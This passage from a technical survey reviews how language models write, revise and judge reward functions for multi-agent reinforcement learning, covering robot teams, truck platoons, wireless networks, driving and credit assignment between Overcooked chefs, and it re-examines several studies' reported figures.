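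A model that keeps its full history may have an advantage over a sliding window, because old evidence can become useful again. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that such evidence can mislead a learner after a change but help it if earlier conditions return. For example, data from last year's harvest are a better guide to this year's harvest than data from last month, but a short window has already discarded them. Run and Ding argue that high average reward does not show that a learner adapts in this way, and call for tests that measure recovery after a change and sensitivity to outdated evidence.

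### What a new reward does to old experience

When priorities change, rewriting the reward function is not enough, because the learner has already stored experience and formed estimates under the old one. Suppose a delivery robot's reward is a weighted sum of its speed and its distance from people. The operator first weights speed at 4 and distance at 1, then swaps the weights to put safety first.

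| Move | Speed | Distance | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, close to people | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Slow, well clear | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Many algorithms keep past moves and their rewards in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. If half of the robot's stored examples of each move have old rewards and half have new ones, both moves average 2.5, so the average rewards don't favor the safe one.

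The learner's value estimates, which predict total future reward from each state, are also wrong. With a discount factor of 0.99, if the reward rises from 1 to 4 per step forever, the correct value rises from 100 to 400. The learner cannot correct its estimates at once because it computes each one partly from its estimates for later states, which are also out of date. PPO normally trains on fresh data, so it avoids most of the stale rewards, but it still uses outdated value estimates to evaluate actions.

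In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026) measured the damage. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, took an instruction such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage" and set weights between 0 and 5 for five features, including collision avoidance and speed. The weighted sum of the features was the potential in a potential-based shaping reward. The agents learned with QMIX, a standard algorithm for cooperative teams, and a replay buffer of 5,000 episodes.

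In Simple Spread, where agents must position themselves to cover a set of landmarks, the team succeeded 74.4% of the time without shaping. Repeatedly updating the weights during training cut this to 15.2%, although the shaping reward was only about 5% as large as the ordinary reward. Smoothing the updates, so that the weights changed gradually, raised success to 86.7%. In a food-gathering task that the team almost never solved without shaping, smoothed updates raised success from 0.1% to 95.9%. Smoothed updates made little difference in a StarCraft battle that the team already won 98.8% of the time. The researchers treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they tested only one environment at each level of success without shaping.

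Keddouri and colleagues attribute the damage partly to a failure of the potential-based guarantee. If a state's potential is 2 when the agent arrives and a weight update makes it 5 before the agent leaves, the potential added on arrival no longer cancels the potential subtracted on departure. The timing rule in Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 proof avoids this mismatch but does not update rewards already in the buffer. The mismatch arises only when weights change within an episode, and they describe updates per episode, so stale rewards and value estimates were probably the larger problem.

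Besides smoothing, they propose freezing the weights for a whole phase of training, which resembles the staged rewards of CRAFT, a system for teams of robots. Another option is to store the features of each state and recompute the reward whenever the learner reuses a record. This would correct the stored rewards immediately, though the value estimates would still take time to adjust.

Keddouri and colleagues motivate their work with the example of an operator who wants to shift a team's emphasis from speed to safety. Potential-based shaping does not suit that purpose, just as it did not suit the health worker's request, because it does not change which policy is best. The reported success rates measure performance on the original task, so they do not show whether the team followed the new instruction.

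Experience collected under an old reward can still be useful after the reward changes once. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports a test of five generated rewards for a racing game, in which some agents started with a second buffer of experience from the previous round of reward design. The extra buffer often helped early in training, and the final policies behaved much like those trained from scratch. The reward stayed fixed after the change, so the learner had time to recover.

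### Rewriting rewards for communication networks

Communication networks are a natural place to try changing rewards during operation because demand shifts constantly and operators have competing goals. *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* predicts that adaptive reward shaping will make such systems more flexible when objectives change. Li (2026), in *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt*, found that it can also make them perform much worse.

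Li simulated a satellite that divides bandwidth among 19 areas. A PPO agent made the allocations, and its reward combined data rate, outages, queues, fairness and a penalty for switching. The traffic cycled through urban, maritime, disaster and mixed patterns. When a CUSUM detector signalled a change, another component set new reward weights. Li compared several ways of setting the weights, including a 4-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned for the task.

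| How the system sets the weights | Data rate, familiar traffic (Mbps) | Data rate, new traffic patterns (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 330.7 | – |
| Hand-written rules | 342.8 | 305.8 |
| Small neural network | 357.9 | 325.2 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 192.4 | 45.3 |

The language model produced valid weights, but they fluctuated far more than the neural network's. Li concludes that inconsistency, rather than a lack of knowledge, caused the collapse. The model also took about 14 seconds per answer.

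Li argues that changing the weights hurts PPO no matter how good the new weights are. In a longer test on new traffic patterns, a network that kept the weights almost constant reached 342.1 Mbps, while weights tuned to each pattern averaged 103.3 Mbps. Limiting changes to one per 1,000 steps reduced performance from 82.6 to 34.7 Mbps.

These results do not isolate the effect of stability. The almost constant network kept the switching penalty between 0.004 and 0.042, whereas the tuned weights set it as high as 0.96, so the two systems rewarded very different behaviour. A cleaner test would hold the tuned weights fixed. With familiar traffic, the rules and the small network changed the weights four or five times and still did slightly better than fixed weights, though the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Occasional changes may therefore be harmless. Data rate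 is also an incomplete measure of success, since the weights for a disaster are supposed to put avoiding outages first.

Li recommends using the language model only to interpret an operator's request and having a small network set the numerical weights. This division makes sense, but the experiment shows no gain from it. The version with a language model scored 0.52 for satisfying the operator's goals, compared with 0.57 for keyword rules and 0.53 for a network that ignored the requests. Li's case therefore depends on the model's ability to distinguish requests that the keyword rules could not.

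A safer approach is to change the reward between training runs. In *LLM-Driven Reward Design for Intelligent RAN Slice Scheduling in Open RAN*, Sousa, Morte and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write a reward program for each request from a mobile network operator. The network served three groups of users with minimum speeds of 30, 15 and 5 Mbps. The first request was to meet these minimums, and the reward penalized only shortfalls. The second was to hold the first two groups at their targets and give the third as much as possible.

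A PPO agent trained on each reward kept average speeds above the minimums, and the third group received more under the second request. The second reward matched the request only loosely, because the operator wanted the first two groups not to exceed their targets but the program leaves a wide range of excess unpenalized. The study has no baseline and does not test changing the request during training.

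Training for each request took more than ten hours of simulated time, and the agent missed the minimum speeds more often early in training than later. An operator whose priorities change every few hours would need policies trained in advance for the likely requests, or one policy that takes the priorities as an input.

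## Writing rewards for teams of robots and vehicles

A reward that works for one robot can fail for two. Suppose two four-legged robots have to get through a gate wide enough for only one. If each earns reward for moving towards the far side, both head for the gate at once and collide. One has to wait, but waiting earns it no immediate reward, and neither can tell what the other is about to do.

A team reward therefore has to favour joint success over individual progress and discourage collisions without teaching the agents to stand still. Each agent also sees only part of its surroundings and cannot learn to respond to something its sensors never detect. Its teammates keep learning too, so a reward that produces cooperation early in training may not do so later.

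Most of the systems below use information about the whole team during training, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. The reward can therefore depend on facts that no single agent could check, such as whether everyone got through a gate. The team usually shares one reward, which doesn't show which agent's actions earned it.

### What goes into the prompt

These systems use versions of the generate-and-revise loop described earlier. The prompt usually contains a task description, the available variables or code, and the required format of the reward. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) also supplies ready-made functions. For two robot arms lifting a pot, these return each gripper's distance from its handle, whether the gripper is holding it, and the pot's height and tilt. *CRAFT*'s prompt also includes an example reward and a reminder that the new reward is for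 a team.

In *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance*, Yao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) list what each robot can observe: its destination, speed and heading, the position and velocity of nearby obstacles, and how far the team is from its intended formation. They calculate the last item themselves instead of leaving the geometry to the model. This measure compares the distances between robots with those in the intended formation, normalized so that the formation can grow, shrink or turn without penalty.

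The resulting rewards are mostly short lists of familiar terms:

| Task | Agents | Main terms in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a shape | 30 simulated robots | Inside the shape, no collision, nearby gaps explored |
| Lifting a pot | 2 robot arms | Reaching, aligning, gripping, lifting, keeping level |
| Moving in formation | 3 robots | Reaching the destination, avoiding obstacles, keeping formation |
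| Forming truck convoys | 100 trucks | Convoy size, trucks on the same road, staying in a convoy |

The model's success depends heavily on the help in the prompt. For the shape-filling task, *LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the model ready-made functions and a series of guiding questions, such as which constraints the robots must satisfy. The researchers ran each version of the prompt 200 times with OpenAI's o1-preview and checked whether the output was logically consistent with their reference code. The success rate was 68.5% with the full prompt, 40% without the questions, 2.5% without the functions and 1% without either.

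Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o answer questions about the simulator's code before writing rewards for trucks. With this step, 99.3% of 600 programs ran, compared with 90.8% without it. Answering the questions eliminated errors such as using variables that did not exist. A program that runs can still reward the wrong thing, so checking whether programs run is a much easier test than Zhu and colleagues'.

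### A reward combined with a rough policy

In LAMARL's task, robots have to spread evenly over a shape such as a letter without colliding. No robot has an assigned place, and each perceives only its surroundings. The procedure has four steps:

1. The user describes the task and supplies the questions and functions.
2. The model lists the constraints and separates basic ones, such as avoiding collisions, from complex ones, such as finding empty space.
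3. It writes a reward function and a prior policy, a rough set of rules for moving.
4. It checks both against its list and asks the user for changes if something is missing.

The prior policy adds up three forces, which pull a robot towards the shape, push it away from its neighbours and match its movement to theirs. The reward is 1 if the robot is inside the shape, clear of its neighbours and finished exploring nearby gaps, and 0 otherwise. Such an all-or-nothing reward gives a beginner little guidance, so the learner also tries to stay close to the prior policy. It maximizes

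$$Q(o, a) - \alpha\,(a - a_{\text{prior}})^2,$$

where $Q$ estimates the future reward of action $a$ given observation $o$, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for departing from the prior policy's action.

Over the 26 letters, the robots covered 58.4% of the shape on average. Mean-shift, a controller that experts designed by hand, covered 58.2%. Robots that learned from a hand-written reward covered 56.3%, and those that learned from a reward inferred from Mean-shift's behaviour covered 54.1%.

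LAMARL's advantage probably comes mostly from the prior policy, and it does not show that the model wrote a better reward than the experts. The hand-written reward is also 1 only when three very similar conditions hold, but the robots using it had no prior policy. For the letter R, the model's reward without the prior policy gave an unevenness score of 0.15 (lower is better), compared with 0.13 for the hand-written reward in the main test.

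Zhu and colleagues report that the prior policy increased sample efficiency by 185.9%. They divided the number of training episodes needed without the policy by the number needed with it. For the letter R, that is 1,360 divided by 720, or 188.9%. Training was therefore about 1.9 times as fast, rather than the 2.9 times that an increase of 185.9% would mean.

LAMARL was slightly worse than Mean-shift at forming the letters L and T. The researchers attribute this to the simple reward, which provides little guidance for corners and narrow passages. Eight real robots also formed several shapes without colliding.

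### Every goal in one reward

Trucks save fuel by driving close behind one another in a platoon. Wei and colleagues simulated 100 trucks travelling between 41 cities in China's Yangtze River Delta. Depending on the scenario, the trucks could wait for one another at hubs, change speed, or do both. In three scenarios, the objective was the fuel saved. In the other three, it was the share of the distance driven in platoons minus a measure of delay. For these, the model had to cover both goals in a single reward from the start.

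GPT-4o first writes four rewards. In each later round, it produces four variations on the best reward. One adds a term, one simplifies the reward, one changes the weights and one starts from a different idea. A team's performance can peak briefly and then collapse, so the system first discards training runs that did not improve and settle down, rather than simply keeping the reward with the highest score. A run's late scores must be higher on average than its early ones, vary less than half as much and follow an upward trend.

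| Objective | What trucks can adjust | Hand-written reward | Eureka | Wei and colleagues | Gain over hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Waiting | 15,324 | 14,451 | 17,314 | 13.0% |
| Fuel | Speed | 11,018 | 10,594 | 10,656 | -3.3% |
| Fuel | Both | 11,115 | 10,009 | 11,904 | 7.1% |
| Platooning and delay | Waiting | 0.610 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 17.4% |
| Platooning and delay | Speed | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.435 | 14.6% |
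| Platooning and delay | Both | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.483 | 21.0% |

The gains, recalculated here from the published scores, average about 12%. Wei and colleagues report 10%, mainly because they divided most of the differences by their own method's score instead of the hand-written reward's. The gains were largest when the trucks had two competing goals, which the researchers suggest people find hard to weight. The hand-written rewards came from earlier work by members of the same team, so other experts might have written better ones.

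All three methods could have done much better. Trucks that can both wait and change speed could in principle copy the waiting-only policy, which scored 17,314 on fuel, but their best score was 11,904. The extra options made the task harder to learn, and none of the rewards offset that difficulty.

The model also had trouble leaving out a goal. In the scenario with fuel and speed, its best first attempt included a time term, although the request was to ignore time. The next version dropped that term and rewarded larger platoons and busier roads. A later bonus for staying in a platoon improved the result further, but the hand-written reward still did better.

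### One goal first

Yao and colleagues gradually built up a reward for three wheeled robots that had to cross an area with moving obstacles while keeping a triangular formation. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, first wrote a simple reward centred on reaching the destination, and the robots trained among three obstacles. The researchers then moved the robots to a harder area with seven obstacles and asked the model for a reward that covered all the goals.

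| Round | Change to the reward | Success rate | Formation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easy area) | Reach the destination and avoid obstacles | 60% | 74.6 |
| 1 | All goals included | 50% | 56.0 |
| 2 | Much more weight on avoiding obstacles | 95% | 73.8 |
| 3 | More weight on formation, other weights adjusted | 100% | 27.2 |

Each correction in the first two revisions helped one goal but left another unaddressed. Formation error rose in round 2 because the model strengthened obstacle avoidance without adjusting the formation weight. Each row averages only 20 episodes, so the increase from 95% to 100% is a difference of one episode.

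After each round, Yao and colleagues gave the model measures of task performance: success, near misses, formation error, time and acceleration. They left out the size of the reward because the model could raise it just by inflating the coefficients. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) similarly switches off the added reward during evaluation and scores teams only on the original one.

In a larger test of 900 episodes, the robots succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 93% for a hand-written reward and 79% for ORCA-F, a conventional collision-avoidance method adapted to formations. The two-point lead over the hand-written reward could be due to chance, but the other differences are clearer. The robots took 11.5 seconds instead of 14.5, and their formation error was 26.7 instead of 37.4.

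No group of robots started with all the goals under the same model, so the experiment cannot show that starting with one goal helped. Yao and colleagues found that the model could lose track of the original requirements after several rounds and had trouble balancing larger numbers of goals. Adding goals gradually makes the model more likely to lose track of requirements, though repeating the full list in every prompt might reduce this risk.

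### A separate reward for each step

CRAFT uses a language model to split a task for a team of robots into at most five steps, such as approaching a pot, gripping it and lifting it, and to write a reward function for each. After the team has trained on a step, a vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, examines snapshots and position data to judge whether the team succeeded. If not, it suggests changes to the reward function and the team tries again, up to three times.

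The policy carries over from one step to the next, and later rewards keep some earlier terms so that the team does not forget what it has learned. Choi and colleagues reset the value estimates at each step, which avoids the outdated estimates described earlier.

One revision for the pot task shows how the advice works. The reward for lifting was proportional to the square of the pot's height, with a weight of 80, and the reward for keeping it level had a weight of 2. If the height was in metres, raising the pot by the required 5 centimetres earned $80 \times 0.05^2 = 0.2$, while keeping it level earned up to 2. A pot on the table is already level, so lifting it added little reward. The revision removed the square, raised the lifting weight to 200 and halved the weight for keeping the pot level. The same lift then earned $200 \times 0.05 = 10$, and the arms succeeded.

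Choi and colleagues tested CRAFT on three tasks, each with two agents: the gate, the pot, and a seesaw that one robot had to steady while the other climbed it.

| Method | Gate | Seesaw | Pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward supplied with the simulator | 0.6% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Eureka, whole task at once | 83.3% | 15.0% | 41.3% |
| CRAFT's final reward, without steps | 15.0% | 24.7% | 8.0% |
| Steps without revised rewards | 27.8% | 21.8% | 25.3% |
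| CRAFT | 78.3% | 59.3% | 94.7% |

The third row is the most direct evidence for working in steps. The same final reward led to 94.7% success on the pot after the earlier steps, but only 8% without them. The fourth row shows that revision mattered too. But on the gate, which has fewer dependent steps, Eureka didn't divide the task and still did about as well as CRAFT.

These figures average the best three of five attempts, so a typical attempt would do worse. Choi and colleagues also gave Eureka only 9 training runs per attempt, instead of its usual 80, to match CRAFT's budget. Eureka's best policies for the pot often twisted the arms into awkward positions that would be hard to reproduce on real robots, because the search selected rewards only for final success.

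The vision-language model judged 30 of 35 final attempts correctly. It never accepted a failure, but it rejected 5 of the 12 successes. Rejecting a success wastes training time but is safer than accepting a failure. On two real robots, the gate policy worked in 13 of 20 runs.

*MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025) made the task harder instead of adding goals. Its agents controlled traffic signals at 16 intersections, and a language model generated harder traffic as they improved. Adding rewards with weights chosen by the model raised the average return only from 157.0 to 158.9, while a looser series of traffic patterns without those rewards reached 160.2. The version with the added rewards had more consistent results, but it also had a prior policy, and the test used only four seeds.

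A task whose steps depend on one another, such as gripping before lifting, therefore seems a good candidate for separate rewards. Fuel and delay have no such order because they matter throughout a truck's journey, and Wei and colleagues showed that one reward can cover both.

### Small models as judges of driving

A language model can also score each action instead of writing code. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this with Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, two small models that run on a single graphics processor. A simulated car drove among scripted vehicles without communicating with them. Only this car learned, so the study does not test learning as a team.

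The simulator's hand-written reward $R$ favours speed and penalizes collisions. During training, the language model read the car's speed and time to collision before and after each action and gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers rescaled this score to a value $s$ between 0 and 1 and combined it with $R$ in three ways. They also tested the language models by having them choose every driving action themselves.

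The results below are for highway driving after 50,000 training steps. A speed score of 0 means 20 metres per second or less, and 1 means at least 30.

| Method | Episodes without a collision | Speed score | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 89% | 0.68 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 drives | 87% | 0.23 | 0.1 |
| Gemma3 drives | 91% | 0.07 | 0 |
| $R + s$, Qwen3 | 91% | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| $R + s$, Gemma3 | 95% | 0.23 | 2.5 |
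| Average of $R$ and $s$, Qwen3 | 57% | 0.78 | 7.8 |
| Average of $R$ and $s$, Gemma3 | 99% | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| Centred score, Qwen3 | 80% | 0.70 | 8.2 |
| Centred score, Gemma3 | 97% | 0.22 | 0.7 |

With Gemma3's scores, the car was safer than with either the hand-written reward or Gemma3 driving. With the average of $R$ and Qwen3's score, it was faster and much less safe than with the hand-written reward. The table therefore does not support Anvar and colleagues' conclusion that the combined rewards fall between the two extremes.

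The three combinations are also the same reward in different forms. The centred version is $R + s - 0.5$, which ranges from -0.5 to 1.5. Rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 gives

$$\frac{(R + s - 0.5) + 0.5}{2} = \frac{R + s}{2},$$

which is the average. The plain sum is twice as large, so it favours the same policy. The gap between 57% and 80% for Qwen3 therefore probably reflects luck in training, not a better way of combining rewards. The hand-written baseline used a single seed, so small differences from it mean little.

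Gemma3 gave more consistent results, with scores that made the car safer and slower than the hand-written reward did in every comparison, across three road layouts and two training lengths. Anvar and colleagues attribute this to a cautious bias in small models, which persisted even though the prompt specified about 30 metres per second when safe. They also note that the simulator favours slow driving, because faster traffic pulls ahead and leaves the road empty. Merging was the hardest task, probably because the car had no information about turn signals or the exact positions of other vehicles.

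### Are hand-made team rewards obsolete?

Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that writing team rewards by hand is becoming obsolete. They say that a phrase such as "work together without collisions" expresses what people want better than a set of reward weights does, that a language model can revise the reward as the agents' behaviour changes, and that people who cannot read code can check a goal written in plain language. They expect the benefits to be greatest in teams, where hand-written rewards are hardest to tune.

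Some results support using language models to write rewards. The rewards supplied with CRAFT's simulators almost never led to success, and model-written rewards gave Wei and colleagues' trucks their largest gains when goals conflicted. But much of the manual work has shifted from writing rewards to writing ready-made functions, guiding questions and measures of success. Without the ready-made functions, LAMARL's model almost always failed.

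Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence from teams is limited, and they rely heavily on work with single robots, including Eureka and CARD. They describe CARD as using a language model to judge behaviour, although CARD's test relies on attempts already labelled as successes or failures.

They also note that most demonstrations involve 2 to 10 agents. LAMARL's 30 robots and Wei and colleagues' 100 trucks well exceed that, but the robots are identical and the trucks all do the same kind of job, so one rule can work for all of them. A team whose members do different jobs would be a harder test. None of these studies measures how the work of designing a reward grows with team size. The real-world trials used at most eight robots in controlled spaces.

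Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test their claims, including one that uses the same description for teams of 2 to 50 agents. They had not run any of them, and they accept that consistently poor results would mean the change is premature. For the near future, they expect engineers to refine rewards that language models draft.

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) has since tested part of the idea. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote one reward program for a family of simulated battles, using teams of five to eight units. Urgun then used the program unchanged to train new teams of ten in two battles that the model had not seen. These teams won 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 51.0% for teams trained with the simulator's default reward and 79.2% for teams trained with a reward from a Eureka-style search.

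A second program, for the cooking game Overcooked, raised scores by 58.2% and 52.5% over the game's default reward in two unfamiliar kitchens. This baseline may be weak because Urgun kept the default reward's bonuses constant, when they are normally phased out during training. The results show that a model-written reward can remain useful when the layout or team size changes. However, each program covered only one game, and every new scenario needed a newly trained policy.

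## Deciding which agent gets the credit

In Forced Coordination, a kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a counter separates two chefs. The supplier can reach the onions and dishes, and the cook can reach the pots and the serving counter, so they can make soup only if the supplier passes items across the counter. The game's built-in bonuses include 3 points for putting an onion in a pot. This bonus is a reasonable measure of the team's progress, but only the cook can earn it. If each chef learns from its own reward, the supplier earns nothing for passing an onion.

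How the reward program divides credit among agents matters only if the learning algorithm keeps a separate reward for each agent. QMIX and many other algorithms train the team on one shared reward, so putting an onion in the pot adds 3 points to the same total whichever chef the program credits.

Giving every agent the team's total reward is simple, but it makes each agent's own contribution hard to detect in a large team. Suppose 30 robots each add 0 or 1 to the shared reward at random. The other 29 make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 2.7, while a robot's own choice changes it by only 1.

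### Comparing with a team that lacks one agent

A difference reward isolates an agent's contribution by subtracting what the team would have earned if that agent had done something neutral:

$$D_i = R(s, a) - R(s, a_{-i}, c_i).$$

Here $R$ is the team's reward, $a$ is all the agents' actions, $a_{-i}$ is the actions of every agent except $i$, and $c_i$ is a default action for agent $i$, such as waiting. The subtracted term does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so when the other agents' actions are fixed, any change that raises agent $i$'s difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. For the 30 robots, the subtraction also removes all the variation that the other 29 cause. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls an early form of this the Wonderful Life reward, after the film in which a man sees what his town would be like without him.

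Difference rewards depend on the reward the team would have received if the agent had taken a default action, so computing them requires a simulator or a learned estimate of the team's reward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) adds that the default action can be hard to choose. One alternative is to subtract the average reward over the actions the agent would normally take.

Difference rewards also may not add up to the team's reward. If a soup is worth 20 and needs both chefs, removing either one loses all 20, so each chef gets a difference reward of 20 and the total is 40. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team. Each chef adds nothing when joining first and 20 when joining second, so each gets 10. Calculating it exactly takes $2^{n-1}$ comparisons per agent instead of one (*When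 Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, 2026). That is 512 for ten agents, so practical methods sample some of the orders.

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) assigns credit within pairs of language models that solve mathematics problems together. It compares the pair's joint result with the result when one model is missing. This often improved the pair's reasoning, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

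### How the built-in bonuses taught chefs to make useless soup

In these methods, a fixed formula divides the credit among the agents. Dogan Urgun and Gokhan Gungor's method, incentive-aware reward repair, instead has a language model write the division into the reward program. It appears in the November 2026 version of *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*.

In this version of Forced Coordination, delivering a soup with three onions earns 20 points, split equally between the chefs, and delivering any other soup earns nothing. But the cook can start cooking with fewer onions, and the built-in bonuses give 3 points for placing an onion, 3 for picking up a useful dish and 5 for picking up any cooked soup, including one that nobody ordered. Each bonus goes to the chef who performs the action.

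Ignoring discounting, these figures give the following rewards for three onions:

| What the chefs make | Cook's reward | Supplier's reward | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three soups with one onion each | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| One soup with three onions | 24 | 13 | 37 |

The team earns a higher total reward from a proper soup than from a one-onion soup, but the cook decides when to start cooking and earns 24 for either. One-onion soups also bring rewards sooner and need less coordination. In 150 test episodes, chefs trained on the built-in bonuses delivered 407 soups, all of them worthless, and 386 contained a single onion.

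### Repairing the reward

Urgun and Gungor limit what a reward program can do. It adds up between 1 and 12 named terms, which it calculates from numbers such as the chefs' positions, the objects they hold and the contents of the pots. It cannot change what the chefs observe or how the game works. Each of the $n$ agents then trains on

$$r_i = \frac{\text{task reward}}{n} + \text{shaping}_i,$$

where the shaping is the sum of the program's terms for agent $i$, cut off at -8 and 8 per step in Overcooked. Dividing the task reward by $n$ means that it enters the team total exactly once. The program must also give the same output for the same input and must never return an infinite value.

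A diagnostic then compares acting with waiting by replaying a recorded moment of the game twice in the simulator. In one replay, a chef acts, for example by starting a pot, while its partner waits. In the other, both wait. The gap is the acting chef's reward in the first replay minus its reward in the second. It should be positive for starting or collecting a proper soup and negative for a worthless one. The built-in bonuses give a gap of 5 for picking up a worthless soup and 0 for starting an incomplete one.

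The gap covers only one step, so it cannot show which action is best in the long run. The repair procedure uses it to decide where to look:

1. GPT-6.1 Sol reads the gaps and the training records for the current reward. It identifies a mismatch, predicts how fixing it would change the chefs' behaviour, and edits the terms responsible.
2. A check on recorded moves shows which terms now take effect and how each chef's reward has changed.
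3. The model can test the edit in up to two short training runs, each a quarter of the normal length, and revise it again.
4. The chefs train for the full length on the new reward. The system records their task return, which counts points for delivered soups and ignores all bonuses.
5. After two candidates, the reward with the highest task return becomes the starting point for a second round.

A search uses at most the equivalent of six full training runs. The best candidate then gets another training run with a new seed, and it replaces the original reward only if its average over the two seeds is higher.

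The table follows one search. A negative gap discourages the mistake.

| Reward | Gap for starting an incomplete soup | Gap for picking up a worthless soup | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonuses | 0.00 | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| Round 1: penalize both mistakes | -1.00 | -0.50 | 0.0 |
| Round 1: add shared credit for placing onions | -0.50 | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| Round 2: make the pickup gap negative | -0.50 | -0.01 | 111.3 |
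| Round 2: also credit the supplier when the cook collects a proper soup | -0.50 | -0.01 | 128.7 |

Penalties alone stopped the chefs from making worthless soups but did not get them to make proper ones. The penalty-only reward had the most strongly negative gaps after the repair began and the lowest return, which is a good reason to select rewards by task return instead of by the diagnostic.

Nearly all of the improvement came when the model shared the credit for placing onions, in an edit that also added a small penalty for holding a dish too early. The diagnostic for Overcooked did not directly measure the credit problem, because it covers only the reward of the chef who acts. The model was also instructed to investigate incentive failures, which may have led it to consider the supplier. A version with the instructions but no measurements would show how much each contributed.

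### How much the repair helped

Urgun and Gungor froze the selected reward and trained new pairs of chefs on it with five unused seeds. They compared it with the task reward alone, a hand-written reward, an adaptation of Eureka, and the same language-model agent without the diagnostic. The hand-written reward for the kitchens uses the built-in bonuses but splits each one equally between the chefs.

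They also tested a foraging game and a second kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages. Each chef in that kitchen has its own ingredients and serving counter, but one is closer to the onions and the other is closer to a serving counter.

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.704 |
| Hand-written | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.664 |
| Eureka pattern | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.742 |
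| Agent without the diagnostic | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.747 |
| Agent with the diagnostic | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.882 |

The agent with the diagnostic came first in all three games. In Forced Coordination, its 87.2 points equal about 4.4 proper soups per episode. In Asymmetric Advantages, its lead over the agent without the diagnostic was small because that agent also found the problem with incomplete recipes and added terms to correct it.

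In the foraging game, two agents have 50 steps to collect three pieces of food, and loading each piece requires both agents. The diagnostic for this game measures how far the team is from a common target. It computes the farther agent's distance to each piece of food, then selects the piece with the smallest such distance.

Suppose food X is 2 steps from agent A and 8 from agent B, and food Y is 3 steps from both. The common target is Y, at a distance of 3. If A steps towards X and away from Y, it gets closer to its own nearest food, but the common distance rises to 4. The hand-written reward gave an average of 0.056 for such moves and only 0.031 for moves that brought the team closer to a common target. The repaired reward gave -0.010 and 0.086, respectively. Teams trained on it collected all the food in 75.3% of episodes, compared with 43.3% for the hand-written reward and 52.7% for the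 agent without the diagnostic.

Five seeds leave a lot of uncertainty about the size of these leads. For Forced Coordination, Urgun and Gungor calculated 95% intervals for the lead of the repaired reward over each alternative, including after twice as much training:

| Compared with | Lead after normal training | Lead after double training |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | -8.8 to 50.3 | -9.6 to 44.3 |
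| Eureka pattern | 2.5 to 41.7 | -13.7 to 28.0 |
| Agent without the diagnostic | 5.9 to 93.9 | -0.4 to 132.7 |

The interval for the hand-written reward already includes zero after normal training, and all three intervals include zero after double training. At that point the repaired reward averaged 168.0 and the Eureka pattern 163.1, so the repaired reward's remaining advantage is mostly speed. Averaged over all of the longer training, it led the Eureka pattern by 12.6 points, with an interval from 4.8 to 18.5.

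The intervals also don't account for chance in the search, because each method searched for a reward only once per game. A second search by the agent without the diagnostic might have found the shared credit too. In Forced Coordination, the Eureka pattern began with the hand-written reward, which already shared the bonuses, while both agents began with the built-in ones.

### The same total, divided differently

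Another experiment tested the division of credit on its own. In the repaired reward, the chef who places an onion earns 3 points and each chef earns another 1.5, so when the cook places one, the cook gets 4.5 and the supplier gets 1.5. Urgun and Gungor compared this split with a version that gives the cook all 6 points. They kept the other terms and adjusted the transfer so that the team's total shaping stayed the same even after the cut-off.

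| Reward | Return with shared credit | Return with credit to the acting chef only |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written bonuses | 65.6 | 0.4 |
| Repaired reward | 68.1 | 0.4 |

Cooperation almost disappeared in both cases. With the repaired reward, useful onion placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The return also fell with every seed in both cases. The intervals for the two falls in return are 40.9 to 91.6 and 52.5 to 83.6, so this result is much more certain than the lead over other methods.

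Even without shared credit, the supplier would have gained from cooperating, since it gets 10 points for every proper soup delivered. But that reward arrives only after the supplier has passed three onions and a dish and the cook has done its part, which rarely happens by accident. The 1.5 points arrive as soon as an onion goes into the pot. Sharing the credit probably works by giving the supplier an early signal, more than by changing which behaviour earns the most points.

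The repaired reward scored 68.1 in this test and 87.2 in the main comparison, each on a different set of five seeds. Its average over all ten seeds is about 78, which reduces its apparent lead over the hand-written reward from about 22 points to about 12. This comparison is rough because the hand-written reward was not run on this test's seeds.

Splitting every bonus equally takes one line of code and was enough to get cooperation. With two chefs, an equal split is hard to improve on. In a team of 30, it would reintroduce the noise that difference rewards remove, but Urgun and Gungor tested only pairs. Someone also has to write a new diagnostic for each game, which requires knowing beforehand which actions count as mistakes.

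### Dividing a single score among steps and agents

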